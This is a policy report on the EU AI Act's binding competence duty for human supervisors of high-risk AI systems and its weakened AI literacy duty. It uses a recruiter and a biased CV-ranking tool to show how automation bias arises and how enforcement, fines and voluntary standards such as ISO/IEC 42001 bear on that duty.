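# Binding AI literacy duties for the human supervisors of high-risk AI systems

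## High-risk AI and the people who supervise it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means putting a person in a position to watch an AI system, question its output and overrule it when necessary. This is becoming a legal duty in the European Union under the AI Act, which is the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems, which can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such a rule is a competence duty, meaning that it sets conditions on who may supervise a system.

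A recruiter might have three hundred applications for one vacancy. Software reads the CVs, compares them with the job description and the firm's earlier hires, scores every applicant and lists the top five. The recruiter can reorder the list, add someone or ignore it. She reads the five CVs, finds nothing wrong and approves the list. But the ranking is wrong because the software gave low scores to people with long gaps in their employment. The strongest applicant, who had spent two years recovering from an illness, was ranked 140th.

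The story is invented, but the tool is an ordinary one, and the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of illustrative examples for the Act, includes one just like it. Recruiters are free to override that tool's rankings, but the Commission still treats them as a "primary input" to the decision that could disadvantage or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

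To notice the problem, the recruiter needed to look at some of the applications near the bottom, because the five CVs were fine and reading them more carefully would not have helped. To think of doing this, she had to know that the software had learned from past hires and that this can disadvantage people with unusual careers. She also needed her own idea of a good applicant, preferably formed before she saw the scores. She needed time to read the applications, and enough standing to tell the manager that the list was no good, even though the manager had bought the software to save that time. A course could teach her some of this, but only her employer can supply the rest.

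### What makes a system high-risk

The Act classifies AI systems by the harm they can do. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are the most strictly regulated of those it allows, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

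An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. Software in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second applies if the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the particular uses named in the annex count.

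Under the Annex III route, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Having a human at the end of the process does not change that purpose. The European Commission states explicitly that a provider cannot make a system "low risk" simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The ranking tool therefore remains high-risk even though the recruiter can override it. Her presence is one condition of using the tool lawfully, and the other conditions still apply.

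The Act exempts some systems on the list if they only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improve work a human has already finished. The exemption covers software that checks a job applicant's bar membership against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", but not software that ranks the applicants. A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their traits or behaviour, is never exempt.

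The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what the Act means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product route.

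### Who is who

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions come from the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces them. The Act has no single word for the person a deployer assigns to human oversight, so this report uses "supervisor", which here does not mean a line manager or a regulator.

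| Setting | What the system does | Provider | Deployer | Likely supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Drafts the reasoning of a judgment from the case file | Legal software company | The court | The judge in the case |
| Hospital | Reads scans and flags possible disease | Device manufacturer | The hospital | A radiologist |
| Hiring department | Scores and ranks applicants | Recruitment software company | The employer or a recruitment agency | A recruiter |
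| Bank | Estimates whether a person will repay a loan | Scoring company, or the bank if it builds its own | The bank or a credit agency | A credit officer |

The last column shows only a plausible arrangement. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources for oversight, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Much of the software that courts use daily falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies tools that draft judgments or suggest how precedents apply to the facts of a case as high-risk, but not tools that transcribe hearings or assign cases to judges by workload. *Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". It leaves open whether anyone other than the judge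 should monitor how the tool behaves.

A hospital can use AI systems that are high-risk under both routes. AI in a medical device is high-risk when the device needs an outside assessor. In practice, this means roughly Class IIa and above on the EU's scale of device risk, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Software that reads scans is a typical case. A system that prioritises emergency patients without any clinical assessment or diagnosis is high-risk under Annex III instead, as the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples show. Under the July amendment, the high-risk rules apply to the emergency system eight months before they apply to the scan-reading software.

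A credit agency may run a scoring system and sell the scores to a lender. The European Commission notes that the deployer need not be the party that uses the score for its decision. In that case, the agency must appoint a competent supervisor, but the person who turns down the mortgage works for the lender. The competence duty may not cover that person unless the lender also counts as using the system under its own authority.

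A deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that takes a general chatbot sold for drafting letters and uses it to rank job applicants could acquire these obligations without writing any code.

### Three jobs that go by the name of oversight

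In each of these settings, people use "oversight" for at least three different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates two of them by the part a person plays in producing the result. One way to tell these two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Some supervisors make each decision themselves with advice from an AI system, and nothing is decided until they act. For example, a judge may read a software-generated risk score before deciding on parole, but parole is neither granted nor denied until the judge rules.

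A supervisor is a switch if they monitor and can step into a process that runs without waiting for their approval. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician in an intensive care unit where software monitors the patients and raises alerts by itself. The clinician can change the order of priority, adjust the thresholds or call a senior colleague, but the alerts come whether or not anyone is paying attention. On a screen, a switch can look almost the same as a gate. The supervisor is a gate if the system waits for them to click "approve", and a switch if it acts after ten seconds unless they click "stop".

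A manager also decides whether to use the system at all. In the hiring example, this is whoever bought the software, chose a list of five and decided how many minutes a recruiter may spend on a vacancy. The job is close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, in which someone sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaved. However, buying or dropping a system is a bigger decision than setting its limits.

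The competence duty in Article 26(2) of the Act covers the people to whom a deployer assigns "human oversight". Baum and Laux treat oversight as inherently corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and actually in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Under this definition, a recruiter who has to click "approve" for every shortlist is a necessary part of the process, but clicking alone does not make her the system's supervisor. Baum and Laux aim to provide useful categories rather than to interpret the Act's own terms, so a court could read the article more broadly. Still, their distinction explains how an organisation can involve a human in every decision without having anyone oversee the system.

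In practice, the person who makes decisions with the tool is often also the person who oversees it, because the employer has nobody else to ask. The duty then applies to the recruiter in her second role, where she is supposed to notice when the tool goes wrong. Baum and Laux see this double role as a problem in itself, since she is checking a process she is part of. They suggest adding someone removed from the individual decisions who looks at patterns across many of them, or designing the software to show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The hiring example supports the first option, because nobody could tell from a single shortlist that the tool marks down employment gaps, but they might by comparing six months of shortlists with the rejected applications.

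The competence requirements largely leave out the manager. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to monitor how the system operates and to suspend its use when the organisation has reason to consider that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Somebody in management has to decide whether to suspend use, but the article sets no standard of competence for that person. This seems the wrong way round, since the manager can stop the harm to every applicant at once, while the recruiter can only help applicants one at a time.

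The Act's rule on AI literacy does apply to the manager. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The duty to promote it covers every AI system, high-risk or not, and extends to a deployer's staff and to others who operate or use AI on its behalf. The duty is light. Since July 2026 deployers have had to take measures that support the development of literacy, but under the same article they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

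A supervisor can be literate in AI without being competent to oversee it. A recruiter may know that hiring software can repeat old prejudices, and be able to explain why, but still fail to recognize that the applicant it ranked 140th was the one to interview.

### Automation bias

Even a well-prepared supervisor is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led one to reject it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a driver turns left past a no-entry sign because her satnav told her to. If she misses her motorway exit because the satnav gave no instruction, even though the road sign was legible, she has made an error of omission, which is missing something the machine did not flag.

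People understandably stop checking a satnav against the road signs, because it is nearly always right and the effort is nearly always wasted. They have even less reason to check a more reliable machine.

In the recruiting example, a recruiter who interviews someone from the top five whose CV plainly lacks a required qualification makes an error of commission. Overlooking candidate 140 is an error of omission, which is probably harder to prevent through training. A supervisor can learn to question the results on the screen, but to catch what is missing they have to search beyond those results repeatedly, and they will usually find nothing.

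Attentive supervisors also cannot help applicants whose files they never see. In one of the European Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels some applicants "high risk", and the employer may then exclude them before any caseworker opens their files. Although human review is formally part of the process, it would be unfair to attribute these exclusions to the caseworker's bias.

Long experience with a system can also erode the independence that a supervisor is there to provide, even though such experience would normally count as competence. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow the software's predictions. When the clinician overrules an alert, that judgement comes partly from the system under review.

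A law can require that the supervisor be trained and have authority, and an inspector can ask for the certificates, but a supervisor who meets these requirements may still fail to prevent harm. Some organisations do not even get that far. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Even if the employer does everything properly, and the recruiter is trained, has the time and may overrule the tool, she still has to notice the wrong ranking, trust her own judgement over the software, and replace its list with a better one, since a supervisor who overrules freely will sometimes reject answers that were right.

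## What the EU AI Act requires of supervisors and their employers

The AI Act states the competence duty in one sentence. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's published text, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the seventy terms that the Act defines, and competence, training, authority and support are not among them. To find out what these words mean for the recruiter, her employer has to read the sentence together with the duties around it. The provider must build a system that people can oversee and must explain how to oversee it. The employer must choose and equip the supervisor. Public authorities can check both organisations and fine them.

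The Act places almost no duties on the supervisor herself. Its penalties apply to "operators", which covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. If a recruiter approves a bad shortlist, her employer may discipline her, but the Act does not let authorities fine her for it unless she is self-employed and therefore also the deployer.

### What the provider must build

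Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build some oversight measures into the software and identify others for the deployer to carry out. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

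The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities, which are the closest the Act comes to a job description for supervisors. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the supervisor to exercise all five, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For a recruiter using a tool that ranks applicants, this means knowing that the tool learned from past hires, and having some way to notice when it ranks a whole group of applicants at the bottom. If the screen shows her only the top five, she cannot do this monitoring, however well she understands the tool. A provider that designs such a screen has arguably not met its own duty under the Act.

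The supervisor must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. A provider could plausibly meet it with a clear warning in the manual and a reminder on the screen, without showing that these make supervisors rely on the system less.

The supervisor must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A credit officer who sees a score of 640 needs to know whether it is a rank or a points total, what it predicts, and whether the difference between 640 and 660 means anything.

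The supervisor must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider can build in the controls for this, but only the employer can make sure that nobody is penalised for using them. Article 14 does not distinguish between overriding a wrong output and overriding a right one, so a supervisor who rejected every recommendation would be fully exercising this ability.

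Finally, the supervisor must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, using a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy with CV-ranking software, because the applications can wait. It is harder in intensive care, where stopping the monitoring software is safe only if the hospital has planned another way to watch the patients.

Article 14 requires the provider to make these five abilities possible, but it does not oblige anyone to check that a particular supervisor has acquired them. A radiologist who never opens the manual may use a system that fully complies with Article 14 without knowing when it tends to fail. Only Article 26(2) requires her to be competent, and that duty falls on the hospital.

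### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a spectator to a list of banned fans, two trained employees would have to confirm the match before anyone turned him away, assuming the law allows such a system there. The system must also be able to log who verified the match.

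This is the only rule in Article 14 that fixes the number of people who must check an output, but it covers only the matches that the software reports. If the software fails to recognise someone on the list, nobody has anything to verify, which is the error of omission again. The article also doesn't explain "separately". If the second person can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, she may rely on the colleague as well as on the software.

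EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake could do the most harm to the person being identified.

### The instructions for use

Article 13, which Osborne Clarke also reproduce, requires the provider's instructions for use to cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and any foreseeable risks. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. They have to state how well the system performs for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which gives the provider some room to leave out the information the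 recruiter most needed.

The instructions for use have more legal force than an ordinary manual, because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow them. Suppose the instructions for the ranking tool require someone to read twenty randomly chosen low-ranked applications for every vacancy. The Act itself contains no such rule, but an employer who skipped this step to save time would struggle to show that it complied with Article 26. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, but ties it to carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

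The employer's duties therefore depend a good deal on how precise the provider's instructions are. Vague instructions require little of the employer, and providers have a commercial reason to write them, since a tool sold as saving time is less attractive if its manual requires staff to review twenty extra applications per vacancy. But a provider that gives too little detail risks breaching its own obligations, which carry the same maximum fine as the employer's.

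### What the employer must supply

The competence duty in Article 26(2) is stricter than the duty in Article 26(1). Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", whereas Article 26(2) requires them, without a similar qualifier, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence. Read literally, Article 26(2) is not met if an employer sends the recruiter on an excellent course but she learns nothing and still lacks the competence.

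The duty in Article 26(2) concerns whom an employer assigns as supervisor, though, not how many errors that person catches. An employer does not breach it merely because a competent, trained and properly supported recruiter overlooks the applicant ranked 140th.

Authority presumably includes at least the power to do what Article 14 lists, so a recruiter who needs her manager's permission to change a shortlist does not have enough. Support is the vaguest of the four terms. It could well include time, access to the rejected applications and a colleague who understands the software, but the Act mentions none of these.

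The employer has further duties that it can meet only if the supervisor knows about them. When it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even if used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. The definition of "serious incident" includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that unlawfully discriminated could cause one without physically hurting anybody. The recruiter supervising the tool is likely to be the first to see the signs, so she needs to know what counts as a serious incident and whom to tell.

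Employers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. If the logs record the right things, they may help in comparing many shortlists to look for a pattern. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing rules on internal governance. This exception does not cover Article 26(2), so a bank must still find a competent supervisor for its credit-scoring system.

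### Literacy for all staff, competence for supervisors

Providers and deployers must already comply with the general AI literacy duty in Article 4, long before the competence duty applies to anyone. Article 4 originally required them to do their best to bring their staff's AI literacy up to a "sufficient level". The July 2026 amendment removed the "sufficient level" and left the lighter duty described in the previous section, which does not guarantee any individual a given level of literacy.

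A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the result as an "obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model". An obligation of means is a duty to take suitable measures, rather than to achieve a given result. An employer that does nothing therefore breaches Article 4, but one that runs a sensible course does not, even if many staff soon forget what they learned. The measures must take account of what staff already know, the context in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it. An employer would struggle to defend showing the same video to recruiters and to canteen staff who use a chatbot to write menus.

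Article 4 prescribes little. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur), organisations do not need standardised training, external certificates or an AI officer, and authorities do not check their measures in advance. The agency still recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

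| | Article 4 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems | High-risk AI systems |
| Who owes the duty | Providers and deployers | Deployers |
| People concerned | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | People who carry out human oversight |
| What they should get or have | Measures that support AI literacy | Competence, training, authority and support |
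| Level | No specific level for any individual | "Necessary", which the Act does not define |
| In application | Since 2 February 2025, in the present wording since 27 July 2026 | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Maximum fine | Depends on national law in most cases | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Recital 91 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, connects the two duties. It includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in the competence that deployers should make sure their supervisors have. The recital also covers the people who carry out the instructions for use, whereas Article 26(2) covers only human oversight.

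The "adequate" level of AI literacy in recital 91 roughly matched the "sufficient" level in the old Article 4. The general duty in Article 4 no longer specifies a level, but recital 91 still does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, does not reconcile the two texts. Its recital 8 explains that strict literacy obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and were a burden, particularly for smaller firms. None of its 47 recitals mentions Article 26, recital 91 or human oversight.

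Article 4 does not require employers to guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy, but this probably does not lower what Article 26(2) requires for supervisors. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level begins with "This obligation", which refers to Article 4's own duty, and the amendment left Article 26(2) unchanged. The European Commission also wrote, when describing its original proposal for the amendment, that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain in place. That was a comment on a proposal, and a recital is not binding by itself, so a court may still have to decide. Until then, the safer reading is that the employer need not guarantee what the recruiter knows as an ordinary user of AI, but must make sure she knows enough before she supervises the ranking tool.

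### When the duties start

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers other people as well as employees, such as freelancers (DLA Piper, *EU AI Act Update*, 2025). Articles 14 and 26 start later, with the rest of the high-risk rules. Until December 2027, an employer that uses a ranking tool has to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but the Act does not require it to assign a competent person to supervise the tool.

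The competence duty may never apply to some high-risk systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the European Union's amendment explains that the date of the first unit determines whether this exemption covers later units of the same type and model. If a company starts selling a ranking tool in November 2027 and does not change its design, an employer that buys the tool in 2029 would, on a plain reading, owe no duty under Article 26(2). Software rarely stays unchanged, so the reach of the duty will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

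Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one redesigns them. A court that uses an old drafting tool will therefore eventually need a competent supervisor for it, but a private employer with an equally old hiring tool might not need one.

For systems on the product route, the amendment also lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital could find that medical device law has replaced some of the provider's oversight duties while its own duty to appoint competent supervisors still applies in full.

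The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028, but the provisions it has to carry over cover system design and providers' duties, not Article 26. A factory whose machines rely on AI for safety may therefore have no competence duty under Article 26, unless the same system also falls under Annex III.

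### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and deployers must cooperate with them. The European Commission says enforcement of the Act begins on 2 August 2026, so any record of enforcing Article 4 can be at most a few months old.

Under the amended Article 99, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that breaches Article 16, which obliges it to make its systems comply with Article 14. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The amendment extended this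 rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies.

These are maximums. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors including how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the organisation was negligent and what measures it had in place. An employer with a serious training programme may therefore pay less even if it put the wrong person in the job.

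The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for some breaches, but not for breaches of Article 4. Member states must still provide penalties for these, but they choose which ones, and can opt for warnings or other non-monetary measures. They also decide to what extent authorities can fine public bodies for breaching either Article 4 or Article 26. A public hospital and a private one could therefore face quite different consequences for the same mistake with the same software.

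One group of operators, those supervised by the AI Office, can be fined as much for breaching Article 4 as for breaching Article 26. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose AI models, mainly those where the same company or group develops both the model and the system. Under the European Union's amendment, it can fine these operators up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for breaching any provision that applies to them, including provisions missing from the Article 99 list. A company that makes a chatbot and has its own staff use it could fall under this rule. An unrelated employer whose staff use the same chatbot would answer to its national authority and face national penalties.

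### What the text leaves open

Neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) sets a syllabus, a test, a minimum number of training hours or a caseload limit. An employer could give the recruiter two hours of training and sixty shortlists a day without breaking any numerical rule. In an eight-hour day, she would have eight minutes per shortlist. If she spent them all on the five CVs at the top, she would have 96 seconds for each and no time for the other 295 applications. An authority that objected would have to argue, without a figure in the Act to rely on, that she lacked the "necessary support".

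The lack of a caseload limit is probably more serious than the lack of a syllabus, because training cannot help a recruiter who has no time to open the applications.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the content of training open, because a radiologist and a credit officer need to know different things, and the Bundesnetzagentur argues that no single solution suits every organisation. But the Act could have required each deployer to check its supervisors in some suitable way without prescribing one course for all. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* said that employers had no obligation to measure what their staff knew, even under the stricter old version of Article 4. Article 26(2) requires no test either, although an employer that has never checked a supervisor's competence will find it hard to prove.

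Official guidance is meant to fill some of these gaps. Article 4(2) requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with the literacy duty. The Commission already has a collection of literacy practices, which data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI* describes as the product of two surveys. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on how to apply the Act, must also adopt recommendations on literacy. Its recommendations are for the Commission and the member states, so they will offer employers common objectives rather than instructions. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced a *Human oversight guideline*, which deals with Article 14 and so with the requirements for the system.

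The most important document for employers is the guidelines on Article 26 that the amended Article 96 requires the Commission to produce. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies and local public authorities when it prepares them. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they lay down and apply penalties. If the Commission used them to explain that "necessary support" includes enough time per case, an employer that allowed 96 seconds per CV would face a much greater risk of a penalty.

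## How a binding duty differs from voluntary guidance

How a rule changes an employer's behavior depends on both its legal force and how precisely it describes the task. Employers will be taking a risk if they ignore the Commission's guidelines on Article 26, even though the guidelines will not be binding. The competence duty is binding, but an employer might satisfy an inspector while giving the recruiter 96 seconds per CV.

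Between November 2025 and July 2026, EU lawmakers considered replacing the binding AI literacy duty in Article 4 with voluntary encouragement, but kept the duty in a weaker form. Nobody proposed dropping the competence duty in Article 26(2).

### The dispute over Article 4

The original Article 4 obliged organisations to do their best to "ensure" that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that it and the member states "shall encourage" organisations to do this. The proposal kept the word "shall" but applied it to public authorities, which would only have had to encourage organisations to act. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, concludes that literacy would no longer have been a legal obligation.

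The Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate, worked from a draft that kept this idea. The Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) reproduces the draft with the governments' remarks. The draft calls the duty ineffective for reasons that later reappeared in the amendment, such as the burden on smaller firms. Businesses had also complained that they could not tell what a "sufficient" level of literacy was, and that this left the authorities a lot of discretion. Germany wrote that the obligation "has caused too many uncertainties among businesses" and asked instead for a recital on the importance of literacy, practical guidelines and free online courses.

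The Commission expected its changes to the AI Act to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Just over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from the literacy change. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the savings estimates for the wider digital package overly simplistic and one-sided.

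The literacy figure is also hard to reconcile with the argument that literacy should be a priority whether or not the law requires it. If firms would train their staff anyway, abolishing the duty saves them only the cost of the paperwork, so any larger saving implies that some firms were planning to stop training.

A binding duty is a heavier burden for small firms. If a suitable course takes 30 hours to prepare, that is three hours per employee in a firm of ten, but less than two minutes per employee in a firm of a thousand. Small firms are also less likely to have anyone who could prepare it. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, cites Eurostat figures showing that 55% of large EU enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all enterprises with ten or more employees.

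Opponents of the change mostly accepted that firms needed help, but did not see why help should replace the duty. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping the duty on the organisations that build and use AI, and said any new public duty should be additional. The Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted to keep the duty, as Niestadt reports, whereas the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the Commission.

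The governments disagreed about how precise the requirements should be, as well as whether they should be binding. Slovenia wanted "stronger and more precise requirements" for everyone who provides or deploys AI. Slovakia accepted the move from a duty to encouragement, but recommended clear, measurable and verifiable non-binding objectives. Estonia wanted to keep the duty and have public authorities help firms meet it. Portugal worried that literacy standards would diverge between countries, and asked for common minimum elements. Some of these comments were preliminary, and they predate the Council's final negotiating position of 13 March 2026.

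Parliament rejected the Commission's approach. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), Parliament's position was that providers and deployers should support the improvement of AI literacy among their staff. The institutions reached a deal in early May.

| Version | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, to their best extent |
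| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Council draft, February 2026 | Commission and member states | The same, with a reminder that high-risk systems carry their own training and competence duties |
| Parliament position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support the improvement of staff literacy |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy, without guaranteeing anyone's level |

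Law firms disagree about how closely the final wording follows Parliament's. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says it does so almost word for word, while A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says it "stops short of the Parliament's more prescriptive formulation". The Research Service's summary fits Cuatrecasas' account better, since it shows that Parliament had also moved from "ensure" to "support".

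Lawmakers responded to the complaint about "sufficient" by deleting the word rather than defining it. This makes the duty easier to understand, but mainly by reducing it. The final text keeps the legal force that Slovenia wanted but lacks the precision.

### What legal force adds

The first difference between the surviving duty and encouragement is that authorities can enforce the duty. The European Commission has confirmed that national market surveillance authorities supervise Article 4. Under the Commission's proposal, an authority could have sent an employer guidance but could not have penalised it for ignoring that guidance. The strength of enforcement depends on the country, because member states set most of the penalties. France warned during the negotiations that people might read the Act's list of fines to mean that breaches of unlisted duties carry no financial penalty.

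A binding duty also gives the employer a reason to keep evidence. To impose a penalty, an authority will normally have to establish a breach, but most of the relevant facts are in the employer's files. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to record the type, content and length of their training and who took part. An employer with no records could face a penalty even if its recruiters are well informed, and because Article 4 is only an obligation of means, excellent records could protect an employer whose recruiters are not.

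After harm has occurred, the injured person can cite a binding duty in a legal claim. Suppose the applicant ranked 140th finds out what happened and sues. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's note on the original wording, warned that failures could lead to "private litigation by affected parties". Whether a court would hear a claim based on Article 4 depends largely on national law, and the applicant would probably also have to show that better training would have led the recruiter to open the file, which is hard to prove. The amendment makes such a claim harder still, because the employer no longer has to aim for any particular level of literacy.

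Legal force also affects competition. Suppose two recruitment agencies are bidding for the same client. One trains its recruiters for two days a year and pays them to read a sample of low-ranked applications, while the other does neither and charges less. The client sees five good CVs from each agency and cannot tell which one missed a better candidate. If training is voluntary, the careful agency may lose the contract because of its higher price. A binding duty is supposed to prevent this by making both agencies bear the costs. But Article 4 only rules out doing nothing, so the cheaper agency could run a short, sensible course and keep most of its price advantage.

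### What the voluntary instruments contain

The best-known voluntary instrument is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It lists outcomes that an organisation can work towards, grouped under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Interface points out that the framework never uses the term "AI literacy" and describes it as asking only that personnel receive risk training relevant to their duties. That describes Govern 2.2 but leaves out two other relevant outcomes. Under Map 3.4, organisations define, assess and document processes for making sure that the people who operate a system are proficient with it, and under Map 3.5 they do the same for human oversight processes. The framework sets no minimum standard, and an organisation can adopt some outcomes and leave out others.

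ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is stricter about competence. Under clause 7.2, an organisation that claims to conform must determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and ensure that they have it through education, training or experience. Where they lack it, the organisation must act and then evaluate whether the action worked. It must also keep documented evidence of competence. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

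Clause 7.2 of the ISO standard therefore requires an organisation to find out whether training worked, a step that Article 4 leaves out. An employer that sends its recruiters on a course has probably taken a measure within the meaning of Article 4, even if the course taught them nothing. However, under the ISO standard the organisation decides what competence is necessary and sets the scope of the management system, so it could seek certification for its customer-service chatbot and leave out the hiring tool.

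The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance focuses less on proof and more on content. The agency suggests building literacy in three stages, first covering the basics of data and AI, then the technology and risks of the systems the organisation uses, and then training for particular roles. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the measures have met their objectives, and refreshing the training when systems change. The agency describes its list of content as neither binding nor exhaustive.

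Interface's proposal goes further for supervisors. It has a basic tier for all staff, a second for people who use AI in their jobs, and a third for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. People in the third tier should be able to recognise malfunctions, detect bias, notice when a system's performance drifts, and know when and how to override it. Their employer should document an assessment of their competence and review it at least once a year, or when the system changes. Interface also puts the procurement of high-risk tools in this tier, which would cover the manager who bought the ranking software, whom the Act's competence duty largely leaves out.

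### How guidance hardens

Voluntary guidance can become legally binding without any change in the law, most simply through a contract. If a hospital's contract for scan-reading software requires the supplier to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a supplier that loses its certificate is in breach. The hospital can then use whatever remedies the contract provides, such as withholding payment or ending the agreement, without involving a regulator.

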